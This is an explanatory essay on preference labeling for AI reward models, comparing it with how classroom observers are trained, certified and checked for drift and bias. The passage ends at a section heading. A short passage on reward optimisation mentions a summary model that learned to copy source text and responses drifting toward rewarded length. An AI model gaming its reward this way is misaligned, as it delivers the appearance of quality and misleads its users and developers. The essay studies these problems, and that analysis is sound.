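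NVIDIA used specialists to label HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor to HelpSteer2-Preference, and training on the newer data gave scores 4.6 points higher on average. The datasets also differ in size and content, so the gain can't be credited to the specialists. UltraFeedback's result calls for similar caution, because the dataset covers 64,000 prompts, over six times as many as HelpSteer2, and most of the seven benchmarks use labels produced by AI models or automatic methods.

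### The same labelers with more information

Liu and colleagues also ran one of the most relevant experiments on labeling procedure while building a set of reward models for the company Skywork AI. They started from existing public comparisons and had fewer than 20 trained labelers check some of the labels over about nine months. Some of the researchers also labeled comparisons.

For each comparison, an AI model first wrote a short profile with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good response, and a guideline for judging that pair. Labelers then followed a written protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult AI models on other questions, but had to make the decision themselves. If a labeler couldn't tell which response was better, the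 team discarded the comparison.

To find out which parts of this procedure mattered, the researchers had the same labelers label three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. They then trained a reward model on each set and averaged each model's benchmark scores.

| What labelers had | Average score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
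| The same, plus the profile | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before any relabeling, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be noise, as could much of the 0.7 points that the profile added. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are less likely to be noise.

The labelers were the same throughout, so better people can't explain this gain. If they worked through the sets in the order shown, practice could explain some of it. Most of it probably came from information that labelers could look up while judging. For example, a labeler who runs the code in both responses doesn't need to be good at judging code by reading it. The last step added both the tools and strict rules for using them, so the experiment can't show whether the tools would have helped as much without the rules.

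### What the 93% measures

Liu and colleagues also compared human labeling with combinations of human and AI labeling. The percentages below show how often each method matched reference labels that people made under the full protocol, with access to AI tools. "Objective" pairs mostly involve questions of fact, math or code, while "subjective" pairs are those on which people could reasonably differ.

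| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI models and people, with similar labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures measure agreement with the reference labels, not accuracy. People without AI tools may have agreed less often partly because the people who made the reference labels had tools they lacked. The AI models in the last row were given similar comparisons with labels from the same reference set, so they could learn the reference labelers' habits as well as their correct judgments.

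Adding AI to human labeling raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs but only 1 point on subjective ones. This fits the reward-model results, since a search engine can show whether a date is correct but not whether a joke is funny.

Checking guided by human labels improved reward models more than checking by the AI models of the time alone. After eight rounds, reward models averaged 79.0 when human labels guided the process and 74.2 when only AI models and an existing reward model did the filtering, compared with 72.2 without any checking.

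The researchers also tried reversing the labels that the checks had rejected, instead of discarding them. This raised the average from 79.0 to 83.0. Most of the rejected labels were probably wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards, because reversing labels that are right half the time produces labels that are still right half the time. Many of the original labels came from AI models, so this doesn't show that human labelers make the same kind of error.

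### Estimating who is right

A developer with several labels per comparison can also try to correct them statistically. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method estimates the true labels and each labeler's reliability, using one to improve the other.

Suppose three labelers judge the same ten comparisons. They all agree on five. Labeler 3 is alone in disagreeing on three, labeler 1 on one, and labeler 2 on one. In a simplified version without ties, the method works like this:

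1. **Guess the true labels.** Take the majority's choice on each comparison.
2. **Estimate each labeler's accuracy.** Labelers 1 and 2 match the majority 90% of the time and labeler 3 matches it 70% of the time.
3. **Recalculate the true labels.** A labeler who is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for their choice, and one who is right 70% of the time gives odds of 2.33 to 1. When labeler 3 disagrees with the other two, the odds that the majority is right are 9 × 9 ÷ 2.33, or about 35 to 1. When labeler 1 disagrees, they are 9 × 2.33 ÷ 9, or only 2.33 to 1.
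4. **Repeat.** Use the new probabilities to estimate accuracy again, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

The estimated accuracies converge to 0.89 for labelers 1 and 2 and 0.63 for labeler 3. Huang and colleagues estimate how often each labeler answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer, rather than a single accuracy, so they can recognize someone who calls too many ties.

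They then give each comparison a weight in training:

$$w = \frac{\tanh(1-H)+1}{2}$$

*H* measures how divided the labelers are, counting reliable labelers' votes more heavily. It is 0 when they all agree and 1 when the weighted vote is evenly split.

| Votes | Comparisons | Probability that the majority is right | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 5 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Labeler 3 disagrees | 3 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
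| Labeler 1 or 2 disagrees | 2 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Huang and colleagues tested the method with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. One dataset had 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers. With Llama-3-8B, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. With another base model, the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. AI models judge both tests.

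Much of the gain may come from dropping uncertain comparisons rather than from knowing which labelers are reliable. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties and dropped them, while simple averaging classed only 12% as ties. Dropping the comparisons in which labelers were least confident, without estimating anyone's reliability, achieved about half the gain on Arena-Hard.

Results from HelpSteer2 raise the same doubt. That dataset doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in each position as one person's work. The method still usually helped. They argue that the distribution of labels differed systematically between positions. But removing contested comparisons could have helped even if a label's position had no connection to who gave it.

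### When a minority looks unreliable

The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues say this assumption is a statistical device and isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but in practice the method counts every label that differs from the estimated answer as an error.

Suppose the three comparisons on which labeler 3 disagreed were all between a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user, and labeler 3 chose the religious reply each time, as many people would. The method gives the majority a 97% chance of being right, although the labelers may just have different values. If a pool contains few religious labelers, collecting more comparisons from it will increase the probability the method assigns to those labelers being unreliable.

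Labeler 3 also loses influence over comparisons that have nothing to do with religion. When labelers 1 and 2 disagree about a fact, labeler 3 has the deciding vote, but the method estimates only a 63% chance that this vote is right. The estimate would have been 89% if the method had rated labeler 3 as reliable as the others.

The same thing would happen if labelers 1 and 2 shared a preference for long responses and only labeler 3 checked the content. Questions with known answers could help distinguish this case from a difference in values. A labeler who answers those questions correctly but often disagrees about replies to grief probably isn't careless.

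Training on all three labels separately would preserve more of the disagreement. When two labelers choose A and one chooses B, the loss is lowest when the model scores A above B by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the developer records only "A", the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even if that label is given a lower weight.

### Comparing trained and untrained labelers

None of these projects compared matched reward models built on labels from trained and untrained people. NVIDIA and Huang et al. processed labels after collecting them, while Skywork gave the same trained labelers more information. Their results show that cleaner or better-informed labels can improve a model, but not how much of that improvement could come from training labelers.

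A fair test would train a random half of one labeler pool and have both halves supply equal numbers of labels for the same comparisons. Skywork's matched sets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabeling, so researchers would need to train several reward models on each half's labels to detect an effect of that size. They should also report the hours spent on training, since the untrained labelers could have used those hours to produce more labels.

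The researchers could test every reward model against questions with known answers, the developer's choices, and the choices of untrained members of the public. If training the labelers improved results on all three, it would have made their labels better for almost any purpose. If it improved only the match with the developer's choices and worsened the match with the public's, it would have taught the labelers the developer's taste.

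## How classroom observers are trained, certified and checked

School districts and AI developers both need many people to judge complicated work by one standard. A classroom observer watches a teacher's lesson, live or on video, and scores it against a written rubric. Education researchers have compared many of these scores with experts' scores, so they know a good deal about what causes observers' errors and how well training and testing control them.

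### What an observer does

One widely known rubric is the Framework for Teaching, developed by the education consultant Charlotte Danielson. It divides teaching into components, such as managing student behavior or using questions and discussion, and observers score each one on a four-level scale. Another rubric, the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), has 12 dimensions and a seven-point scale.

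Each level on a scale has a written description. Wood, Tocci and colleagues (2014), in *Building Trust in Observations*, reproduce part of a four-level rubric from the public schools of Washington, D.C., which works in a similar way to Danielson's. It covers how often a teacher checks that students understand:

| Level | The teacher checks for understanding |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | at all key moments |
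| Effective | at almost all key moments |
| Minimally effective | at some key moments |
| Ineffective | at a few or no key moments |

The observer writes down what the teacher and students say and do, leaving out opinions, and sorts this evidence by component. For each component, the observer then picks the level whose description fits best.

Observers can read the descriptions differently, even though they look clear. Suppose one observer counts eight key moments in a lesson and sees the teacher check for understanding at six of them. That observer might choose "minimally effective". Another observer of the same lesson, who thinks only those six moments were key, would choose "highly effective". They agree about what the teacher did, so training has to teach them what a key moment is.

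### Training for the Measures of Effective Teaching project

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Gates Foundation, recorded lessons by volunteer teachers in large US school districts. According to the Gates Foundation's *Measures of Effective Teaching* (2018), which describes the scoring data, the project trained more than 800 people to score over 15,000 videos using five rubrics. All of these observers were current or former teachers with a bachelor's degree, and more than three-quarters had taught for at least six years, so the project had selected for expertise before training began.

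The training depended on videos that experts had already scored. *Foundations of Observation* (Joe, Tocci and colleagues, 2013), written by members of the team that built the scoring system at ETS, a US testing organization, describes the process. Experts first scored each video alone, noting when each important piece of evidence appeared, then met to settle their differences and agree on a score. The project treated these agreed scores as the true ones and had at least 50 such videos for each rubric.

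But agreement between experts can be misleading. Joe and colleagues advise districts to keep changing which experts work together, because a fixed pair can share a bias or drift in the same direction without anyone noticing. An assertive partner can also create false agreement. The OpenAI researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing summaries, but that figure may be misleading for the same reasons.

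Observers trained for 17 to 25 hours, depending on the rubric, mostly online and at their own pace. As in frame-of-reference training, they learned a shared standard and practiced applying it to examples that experts had scored. Joe and colleagues say the training is partly about unlearning, because experienced educators arrive with their own ideas of good teaching and so score the same lesson differently.

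Observers also had to complete a module on bias. They recorded word associations and their immediate reactions to written and filmed scenarios, then listed "triggers" that might lead them to score a teacher too high or too low. Nobody could fail this module, so completing it was no evidence that an observer had become less biased.

### The certification test and later checks

After training, observers took a certification test of about four hours, in which they scored videos and the project compared their scores with the experts'. The pass mark depended on the rubric:

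- **Framework for Teaching:** At least 50% of scores had to match the experts' exactly, and no more than 25% could be off by two or more levels.
- **CLASS:** At least 70% of scores had to be within one point of the experts'. The original mark was 80%, but the rubric's developers lowered it so that more people would pass.

On average, 77% of observers passed. The pass rate ranged from 56% for a mathematics rubric to 83% for the Framework for Teaching. A pass rate alone doesn't measure how much observers learned from the training.

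The difficulty of the Framework for Teaching's pass mark, which Joe and colleagues call fairly stringent, depends on which lessons are in the test. On a test with 16 scores, all of which the experts put at level 2 or 3, an observer who chose between those two levels by coin toss would never be off by two levels and would pass about 60% of the time. If the experts had used all four levels equally often, the same observer could pass only by guessing all eight of the 2s and 3s correctly, a chance of at most 1 in 256.

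A good test therefore needs lessons from the whole range, as Joe and colleagues recommend. Such lessons can be hard to find, since up to 90% of MET's scores on some components of the framework fell into two of the four levels. The CLASS mark should also be treated with caution, because an observer who gives everything a 4 is within one point whenever the experts give a 3, 4 or 5.

The project kept checking observers after they had passed:

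| Check | When | What happened after poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Certification test | After training | One more attempt, then exclusion |
| Calibration on expert-scored videos | Start of every shift | One more attempt, then no scoring that day |
| Expert-scored videos hidden among the others | During the work | Help from a supervisor |
| Double scoring, in which two observers score the same lesson | During the work | Used to monitor quality |

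On a typical day, about 9% of observers failed calibration and went unpaid for that day. Their supervisors, called scoring leaders, had passed a harder test that also asked them to justify their scores. Ordinary observers only had to give the scores, so they could pass even if their reasoning was wrong.

Joe and colleagues explain that the project lowered some pass marks because it needed enough observers to finish scoring on time. After that, more of the observers who passed needed help with calibration.

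### One observation, or two

MET's online observers didn't know the teachers they scored, but in ordinary schools the observer is often the principal. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* (Ho and Kane, 2013) tested how well school staff score teachers in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the rubric is adapted from Danielson's.

The observers were 53 principals and assistant principals, and 76 peer observers, teachers on leave from the classroom. The district had trained and certified them all. They scored videos of lessons by 67 volunteer teachers. Each observer gave 24 scores, for a total of more than 3,000.

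The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) reports the reliability of classroom observation scores, on a scale where 1 would mean that scores depended entirely on the teacher. When one administrator from the teacher's school watched one lesson, reliability was 0.51. It rose to 0.58 if the same administrator watched a second lesson, and to 0.67 if a different administrator from the school watched the second lesson instead. Both options take the same amount of observers' time, but using a second observer raised reliability more than twice as much.

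A formula for reliability explains the difference. It divides the variance that comes from real differences between teachers by the total variance, including error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{T}}{\sigma^2_{T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{O}}{n_{O}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{L}}{n_{L}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{R}}{n_{R}}}$$

*T* stands for the teacher, *O* for the observer, *L* for the lesson and *R* for the residual, which is everything else, such as a momentary lapse of attention. The district can reduce each kind of error by averaging over more observers (*n*<sub>O</sub>), lessons (*n*<sub>L</sub>) or scores (*n*<sub>R</sub>).

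The published reliabilities are enough to estimate most of these variances. If the total variance of a single observation is 1, the teacher's share is 0.51 and error makes up the other 0.49. Having the same administrator watch a second lesson halves the lesson and residual variances but doesn't change the observer variance. Reliability rises to 0.58, so the total variance must fall to 0.51/0.58, or about 0.88. The drop of 0.12 is half of the lesson and residual variances, so together they come to about 0.24, which leaves about 0.25 for the observer.

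The third published figure provides a check. A second lesson watched by a second administrator halves all the errors, so reliability should be 0.51/(0.51 + 0.245), or about 0.675. The published figure is 0.67. The same variances give estimates for other arrangements:

| Observers | Lessons watched by each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.51 (published) |
| One | 2 | 0.58 (published) |
| One | 4 | 0.62 |
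| One | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| Two | 1 | 0.67 (published) |
| Two | 2 | 0.73 |
| Four | 1 | 0.81 |

By this estimate, an administrator who watched a teacher every day for years would be no more reliable than two administrators who each watched one lesson. Watching more lessons can't correct an observer's general severity or mistaken opinion of a particular teacher. Ho and Kane found that when observers formed a good or bad impression of a teacher from the first few videos, it tended to linger.

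Short visits by several people can also be an efficient use of observers' time. Scores based on the first 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60% as reliable as scores for the full lesson, but took a third of the time. One full observation by the teacher's administrator plus three 15-minute observations by different peers had a reliability of 0.67, the same as two full observations by two administrators. However, some parts of the rubric often didn't come up in the first 15 minutes.

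### Administrators and their own teachers

On the four-point scale, administrators scored their own teachers about 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than peers did. If an administrator adds the same amount to every teacher's score, the ranking within the school doesn't change. But when each administrator scores only one school, differences in how generous they are can change how teachers rank across the district.

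Administrators ranked their own teachers much as outside observers did, and they saw larger differences between teachers. This evidence is too weak to support the MET project's conclusion that personal bias wasn't swaying the administrators. An administrator could still favor one or two teachers even if the rankings were similar overall, and the teachers were volunteers with nothing at stake.

The larger differences may not reflect better judgment either. Administrators also know teachers' reputations, so two from the same school can give similar scores for reasons unrelated to the lesson in the video. The reliability formula counts that agreement as a real difference between teachers, so the figure of 0.67 could be too high.

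The American Institutes for Research's *Classroom Observations* describes research that was less favorable to administrators. Scores from evaluators outside the school predicted how much a teacher's students would learn the following year better than scores from administrators inside it did, which the researchers attributed to bias among principals. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because administrators could rank teachers roughly as outsiders do and still be worse at predicting how much students learn.

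Reliable scores are also only loosely related to student learning. When MET averaged four observations by two trained observers, the average scores correlated at 0.14 with students' gains on state tests and 0.25 with their gains on tests of more demanding skills. Noise in these measures lowers the correlations, and good teaching may have benefits that tests miss. Still, a district couldn't confidently use observation scores alone to predict which teachers' students will learn most.

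### Can a short test identify good observers?

Certification and calibration assume that a few scored lessons can show how accurate an observer is. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* (2024) tested this assumption with MET's calibration videos and hidden check videos. It measured an observer's error on each video as the distance between the observer's average score and the experts' average score.

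Even though these observers had passed certification, their typical error was about as large as the standard deviation of observers' scores across all lessons, or larger. An error of one standard deviation would make an average lesson look better or worse than 84% of lessons. The pass marks were evidently too low to guarantee that observers could tell good lessons from bad ones within the range they usually saw.

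Differences in overall accuracy between observers also explained less than 10% of the variation in the size of errors. For most of the rubrics and datasets, more than half of the variation had no stable pattern. When observers scored the same video again, an average of 17 days later, they often made different errors.

The reliability formula works for observers as well as teachers. If differences between observers account for a share *s* of the variation in error, then the reliability of a test with *V* videos is

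$$\frac{s}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{V}}$$

Even with *s* at 10%, the top of the range, reliability is only 0.10 for a calibration exercise with one video, 0.36 for a typical certification test with five, and 0.69 for a test with 20. The researchers estimate that a CLASS observer who made no errors on a five-video test could still have a true average error of 1.3 standard deviations. They conclude that more than 20 videos would often be necessary, which is more than most projects can manage.

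Allowing retakes weakens the test further. An observer with a 50% chance of passing each attempt has a 75% chance of passing within two. The study also cites 2018 simulations by White that raised doubts about whether certification results are stable, and White's concern that the standards were too low.

Certification may still be useful despite these results. MET had already excluded the people who failed it, which makes differences among the remaining observers harder to find. Among unscreened applicants, a short test may catch people who haven't learned the rubric, much as an attention check caught careless workers on Mechanical Turk. It is much less useful for deciding which of two competent observers is better, or whether to stop someone's pay after one bad morning.

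The researchers would keep calibration to find and correct misunderstandings. But they warn that observers who discuss a video without an expert score may all settle on the same wrong reading of the rubric. Double scoring wouldn't reveal such a shared error. In MET's data, probably 5% to 15% of the variation in error came from videos that observers in general misjudged.

If most observer errors vary from lesson to lesson, dismissing the weakest observers won't improve the scores much. The researchers suggest making rubrics easier to apply and improving the training. A district can also use more observers per teacher.

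### Drift

Observers' standards can also drift after they pass the test. To catch drift in one person, Joe and colleagues recommend that a district regularly give that person videos to score that experts have already scored. To catch drift in a whole group, they recommend having observers score videos that the same group, or a similar one, scored in the past.

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied CLASS scores for 458 middle school teachers over two years. They point out that scores can change over time because the teaching has changed or because observers have become stricter or more generous. These two causes are easy to confuse when observations are live.

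Suppose lessons average 2.8 in the fall and 3.0 in the spring. If the lessons were recorded on video, observers can score the fall lessons again in the spring to check whether the teaching or the scoring changed. If the fall lessons now average 3.0, the observers have changed and the teaching probably hasn't. If they still average 2.8, the teaching has probably improved. Alternatively, observers can wait until all the lessons are recorded and score them in random order, so that a change in the observers affects fall and spring lessons equally.

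MET's daily calibration could prevent some drift by comparing observers' scores with a fixed set of expert scores. But observers knew when they were being calibrated, and some may have been more careful then than during the rest of the day, so the hidden videos were a better check. Calibration also can't correct drift among the experts who supply the reference scores.

### The observer's identity and the teacher's

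Most of MET's observers had similar expertise, so the project can't show whether people who had never taught could have learned to score equally well. Apart from expertise, observers' demographic background and beliefs can affect scores in several ways, which the breakdown of errors in *Monitoring Rater Quality* helps to distinguish. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Pattern of error | How identity could cause it | Share of variation in error size |
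|---|---|---|
| An observer is less accurate on all lessons | A strong belief about teaching that conflicts with the rubric | Under 10% |
| An observer repeatedly misjudges particular lessons | Favoring teachers of the observer's own race | Up to 30%, combined with the next row |
| All observers misjudge the same lesson | Marking down teachers whose students struggle | Up to 30%, combined with the previous row |
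| No stable pattern | None | More than half in most cases |

The shares are upper limits on the effect of identity, because each pattern also has other causes. For example, all observers might misjudge a lesson because the rubric doesn't clearly cover what happened in it.

The small share in the first row limits how much any lasting trait, such as age, race or belief, could explain who scored accurately. However, certification may have removed the people whose beliefs clashed most with the rubric, so beliefs could matter more among new applicants. The study also measured the size of errors but not their direction. If one group of observers scored every lesson 0.3 points too high and another 0.3 points too low, the groups would look equally accurate, but a teacher's score would still depend on which group the observer came from.

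To find out whether observers favor teachers like themselves, researchers need to separate the effect of the observer's identity from that of the teacher's, which they can do when two observers score the same lessons. Suppose observer A's scores average 0.3 points higher than observer B's for teachers who share A's race but not B's, and 0.1 points higher for all other teachers. A is therefore slightly more generous in general, and the remaining 0.2 points are connected with race.

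The comparison can't show whether A scores these teachers too high or B scores them too low. Expert scores could help settle that, but the experts' own racial backgrounds could affect their scores too. With only two observers, the gap could also come from personal taste, so researchers would need many observers from each group.

A different problem is that a teacher's students can influence every observer in the same way. *Monitoring Rater Quality* gives the example of bias against certain kinds of classroom, citing Campbell and Ronfeldt (2018). A class that arrives far behind may ask fewer questions and lose focus more often. If observers blame the teacher for this, the teacher's score will be too low, however many observers the district sends. Joe and colleagues describe a similar danger with the curriculum, that a rubric meant to measure teaching may give high scores to teachers who have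 better materials.

MET's second year offers a way to study this. Principals drew up class lists, and researchers randomly assigned them to teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school. If teachers with lower-achieving classes then received lower observation scores, the students would be the likely cause, since chance decided who taught them. Researchers would still have to work out whether observers were biased or the lessons really had gone worse, in which case the scores could be accurate about the lessons but unfair to the teachers.

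If observers of every background mark down teachers whose students struggle, a more diverse group of observers wouldn't help. A district could reduce that error by adjusting scores for the makeup of the class, or by training observers to judge the teaching separately from how well the students are already doing.

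## How preference labeling differs from classroom observation

No study appears to have tested preference labelers and classroom observers side by side, so any comparison is an inference from separate evidence. The two kinds of work are sometimes similar. For *PATS* (2026), a study of AI tutors, researchers hired 120 teachers to read pairs of tutoring conversations and choose the one that gave the better learning experience. But their choices can't show whether scoring the same conversations against a rubric would have given a different result.

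The two jobs differ in several ways that affect which errors matter:

| | Classroom observer | Preference labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | A score for each quality in a rubric | Usually a choice between two responses |
| Reference | A score that experts agreed on | The developer's choice, a known answer, or nothing |
| Use | Averaged for one teacher | Pooled over thousands of prompts to train a model |
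| Who suffers from errors | The teacher | The trained model's users |
| Knows whose work it is | Often, in ordinary schools | Rarely |
| Can check facts | Only what happened in the lesson | Yes, if the project allows time and tools |

### Severity cancels in a choice

A strict observer gives every lesson too low a score. Suppose two responses deserve scores of *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, and a strict judge takes *c* points off both. The difference between them stays the same:

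$$(s_A - c) - (s_B - c) = s_A - s_B$$

If response A deserves 4 and response B deserves 3, a judge who takes 1 point off both scores them 3 and 2, and still prefers A by 1 point. The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so the judge's severity has no effect on the reward model.

British exam boards have asked examiners which of two scripts is better partly because this removes disagreements caused by differences in strictness. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that examiners used to decide whether another board's scripts were above, at or below a grade boundary, which each examiner had to keep in mind. A strict examiner could put two scripts below the boundary that a lenient one put above it, even though they agreed about which script was better.

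Observer calibration is partly meant to correct for severity, which is less of a problem for preference labels because they are comparisons. In the Florida scores, roughly a quarter of the variation in a single observation was connected with the observer. A comparison would remove whatever part of this came from the observer's general severity, but not the part that came from a mistaken opinion of a particular teacher.

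Differences in severity can affect the results again if the developer compares one person's score for response A with another person's score for response B. Allowing ties creates a similar problem, because some people call ties much more readily than others. The British studies that Bramley reviews didn't allow ties, and some judges were told to toss a coin if they couldn't decide.

Graded preferences have the same weakness. Two labelers may agree that response A is better by 0.8 points, but one calls this "slightly better" and the other "much better". NVIDIA's weighting would count the second label three times as heavily. A developer can correct for such habits if it knows who gave each label. Outside researchers often can't, because preference datasets do not reliably identify their labelers (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

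### A taste for length does not cancel

Now let the judge also add a bonus of *b* points for each unit of length, with the responses' lengths written as *ℓ*<sub>A</sub> and *ℓ*<sub>B</sub>:

$$(s_A + b\ell_A - c) - (s_B + b\ell_B - c) = (s_A - s_B) + b(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Comparing two responses removes only the errors that affect both equally, such as the labeler's severity *c*. A bonus for length remains unless the responses are equally long, and a bonus for a confident tone remains unless they sound equally confident.

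Researchers can find such a bias by changing a feature that shouldn't matter and seeing whether people's choices change. Research Matters' *Editorial* describes this as a check on exam judges, and *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* investigated four features, including handwriting and spelling. A developer could show labelers two versions of an answer with the same content, one of them wordier. Labelers who don't favor length should choose the wordier version no more than half the time. Labelers with the bonus of 1.0 from the earlier shared-bias example would choose it 73% of the time.

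Judges also need a similar idea of quality, and comparing work doesn't give them one. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared geography essays, and their combined ranking of 564 essays had a reliability of 0.97. Even so, the researchers found evidence that judges needed to be teaching at the level they were judging. The 0.97 may be too high, because a computer used earlier results to choose which essays to pair. In *Comparative judgement in education research*, Jones and Davies (2023) warn that this can inflate reliability and recommend random pairs.

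Comparisons can also be wrong when taken together. *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* reports that experts' paired judgments of exam difficulty came close to a statistical benchmark in mathematics but not in science.

### Do comparisons need less training?

Jones and Davies say that people usually need no training to compare two pieces of work, whereas classroom observers need long training. Comparison cancels out differences in how severely people judge, which may explain some of this difference. The purpose also differs. Jones and Davies recommend several judges because experts value different things, and they treat the combined ranking as the measure of quality. A developer that wants labelers to apply its own written policy still has to teach them that policy.

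Some direct evidence suggests that comparing is easier than scoring. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes experiments in which Henkel and Hills (2023) had crowd workers judge students' work both ways. Comparing raised alpha from 0.66 to 0.80 on short written answers, and from 0.70 to 0.78 on recordings of students reading aloud. Accuracy on the written answers rose by 13%. Thomas and colleagues note that RLHF also uses comparisons.

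The gain in accuracy is more convincing than the gain in alpha, because changing the format can alter chance-corrected agreement even when people judge no better. Students' answers also tend to differ from each other more than two responses from one chatbot do, and Jones and Davies point out that comparisons become easier as the differences grow.

### One teacher or thousands of prompts

A teacher's score usually depends on a few observations. If one of two observers is 0.4 points too strict, the teacher's average falls by 0.2, which could affect a decision about their job. An observer who is too generous to a different teacher doesn't correct that error.

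One labeler's errors matter much less in preference labeling than one observer's errors do in classroom observation, because the reward model learns from everyone's labels. If 100 labelers contribute equally and one of them chooses at random, the reward model would learn a difference of about 0.99 on pairs where the better response should score 1.00 higher.

This protection is weaker when a few people do most of the labeling, as in Anthropic's early data. A single accountant who labels every tax question could determine what the reward model learns about tax, even if those questions are a tiny share of the data.

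Pooling labels doesn't remove a bias that all the labelers share, and training another model to earn high scores can make its effects worse. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 responses to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Quality varies across responses with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the bonus for length varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If both follow bell curves, the chosen responses will on average be 1.58 points better than the mean response and 0.79 standard deviations longer, though the extra length doesn't improve them.

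Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so it can move responses further toward what gets rewarded than picking from existing responses can. OpenAI's 2019 summary model, for example, learned to copy from the source text. Teachers can also learn what observers reward and adjust their lessons, but they get far fewer scores to learn from.

### What a model learns from unreliable observers

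Classroom ratings also show that a model can agree with people for the wrong reasons. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) trained language models to score math lessons from transcripts, using experts' ratings of lesson videos. The 63 experts had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and attended regular calibration meetings. Even so, two experts' scores for the same lessons correlated at only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on which of 13 qualities they scored.

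The trained models' scores correlated with an expert's at 0.33 to 0.57. On every quality, a model agreed with an expert more closely than another expert did. This is possible because a model that learns from many raters can average out their random errors. If two raters' scores are equally noisy measures of the same thing and correlate at *r*, a noiseless score would correlate with either at √*r*. For the quality of teachers' explanations, the experts' scores correlated at 0.27, so a noiseless score could reach about 0.52. The trained models reached 0.46. A noiseless score can still be wrong, though, and Hardy warns that a model would carry over its raters' average bias.

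The trained models did worse on a stricter test of their scores for teachers' explanations. Hardy estimated that lasting differences between teachers accounted for 15% of the variation in the experts' scores and none of the variation in the models'. Hardy suggests that the models had learned speech patterns that tend to accompany high scores but have little to do with how well a teacher explains. The problem didn't affect every quality equally, since across all 13 qualities the models did nearly as well as the experts (10.6% compared with 11.4%).

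The models were also biased against Black teachers on the quality that experts agreed about least. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that quality had the top rating, and Hardy thinks the models learned too much from this small and possibly biased sample. Someone who checked only whether the models agreed with the experts would have missed both problems. Hardy concludes that schools should not use the models yet, even with a person checking their scores.

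Adding raters doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate lessons from the same project. Because raters use scales differently, they compared how raters ordered pairs of lessons. The models agreed with each other more than with human experts. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models were unanimous, those ratings often matched students' learning gains less well. Estimates of learning gains are noisy, and these were AI raters, but people who share a bias could also reach a misleading consensus.

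### Alternatives to agreement

Thomas and colleagues argue that education researchers rely too heavily on agreement to judge their labels. They suggest adding other checks, including expert labels and tests of whether the labels predict something useful.

Thomas and colleagues' example of expert labeling involved two experts who checked doubtful labels in existing datasets, then discussed every item on which they disagreed. The experts' agreement (kappa) rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after discussion. Thomas and colleagues present this as an improvement in the labels, but the experts may only have conformed to each other.

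A more independent check is whether graders' scores predict another measure of the same skills. In one study, trainee tutors answered both written and multiple-choice questions about the same skills. Human graders' scores for the written answers correlated at 0.42 with the multiple-choice scores, and two AI models' scores correlated at 0.41 and 0.48. The multiple-choice questions had fixed answers, so a bias shared by the graders couldn't have produced these correlations unless it was also correlated with the trainees' knowledge.

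Thomas and colleagues also want researchers to test whether using the labels improves learning. For preference labels, a developer could check whether code from the preferred response passes tests that the labeler never saw, or whether users who receive that response solve their problem sooner. It's harder to think of such a test for whether a response is too preachy, and there the developer may have nothing better than people's preferences.

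### Familiarity, time and facts

Principals usually know the teachers they observe, and in Florida they rated their own teachers slightly more generously. Labelers seldom know which model wrote a response, although they may recognize the model by its style. British exam boards usually avoid asking judges to compare scripts from their own board. A developer could similarly avoid asking engineers to judge a model they helped build.

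Observers also have less control over their time than labelers, who can read at their own pace. In the lessons that Hardy and Kim studied, observers using the mathematics rubric scored all 13 qualities every 7.5 minutes, or about one score per 35 seconds of teaching. At a third of a second per word, close to the pace in the rereading experiment, a labeler would take a little over two minutes to read two 200-word responses, and longer to check them.

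A classroom observer has to judge mainly from what people say and do in the lesson, and can't look up whether a quiet student understood it. A labeler can check a response by searching for a date or running a piece of code. Skywork's reward model improved when its labelers followed a protocol that included such checks. For factual questions, giving labelers time and tools may improve their labels more than further training in how to judge.

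### Which observer practices carry over

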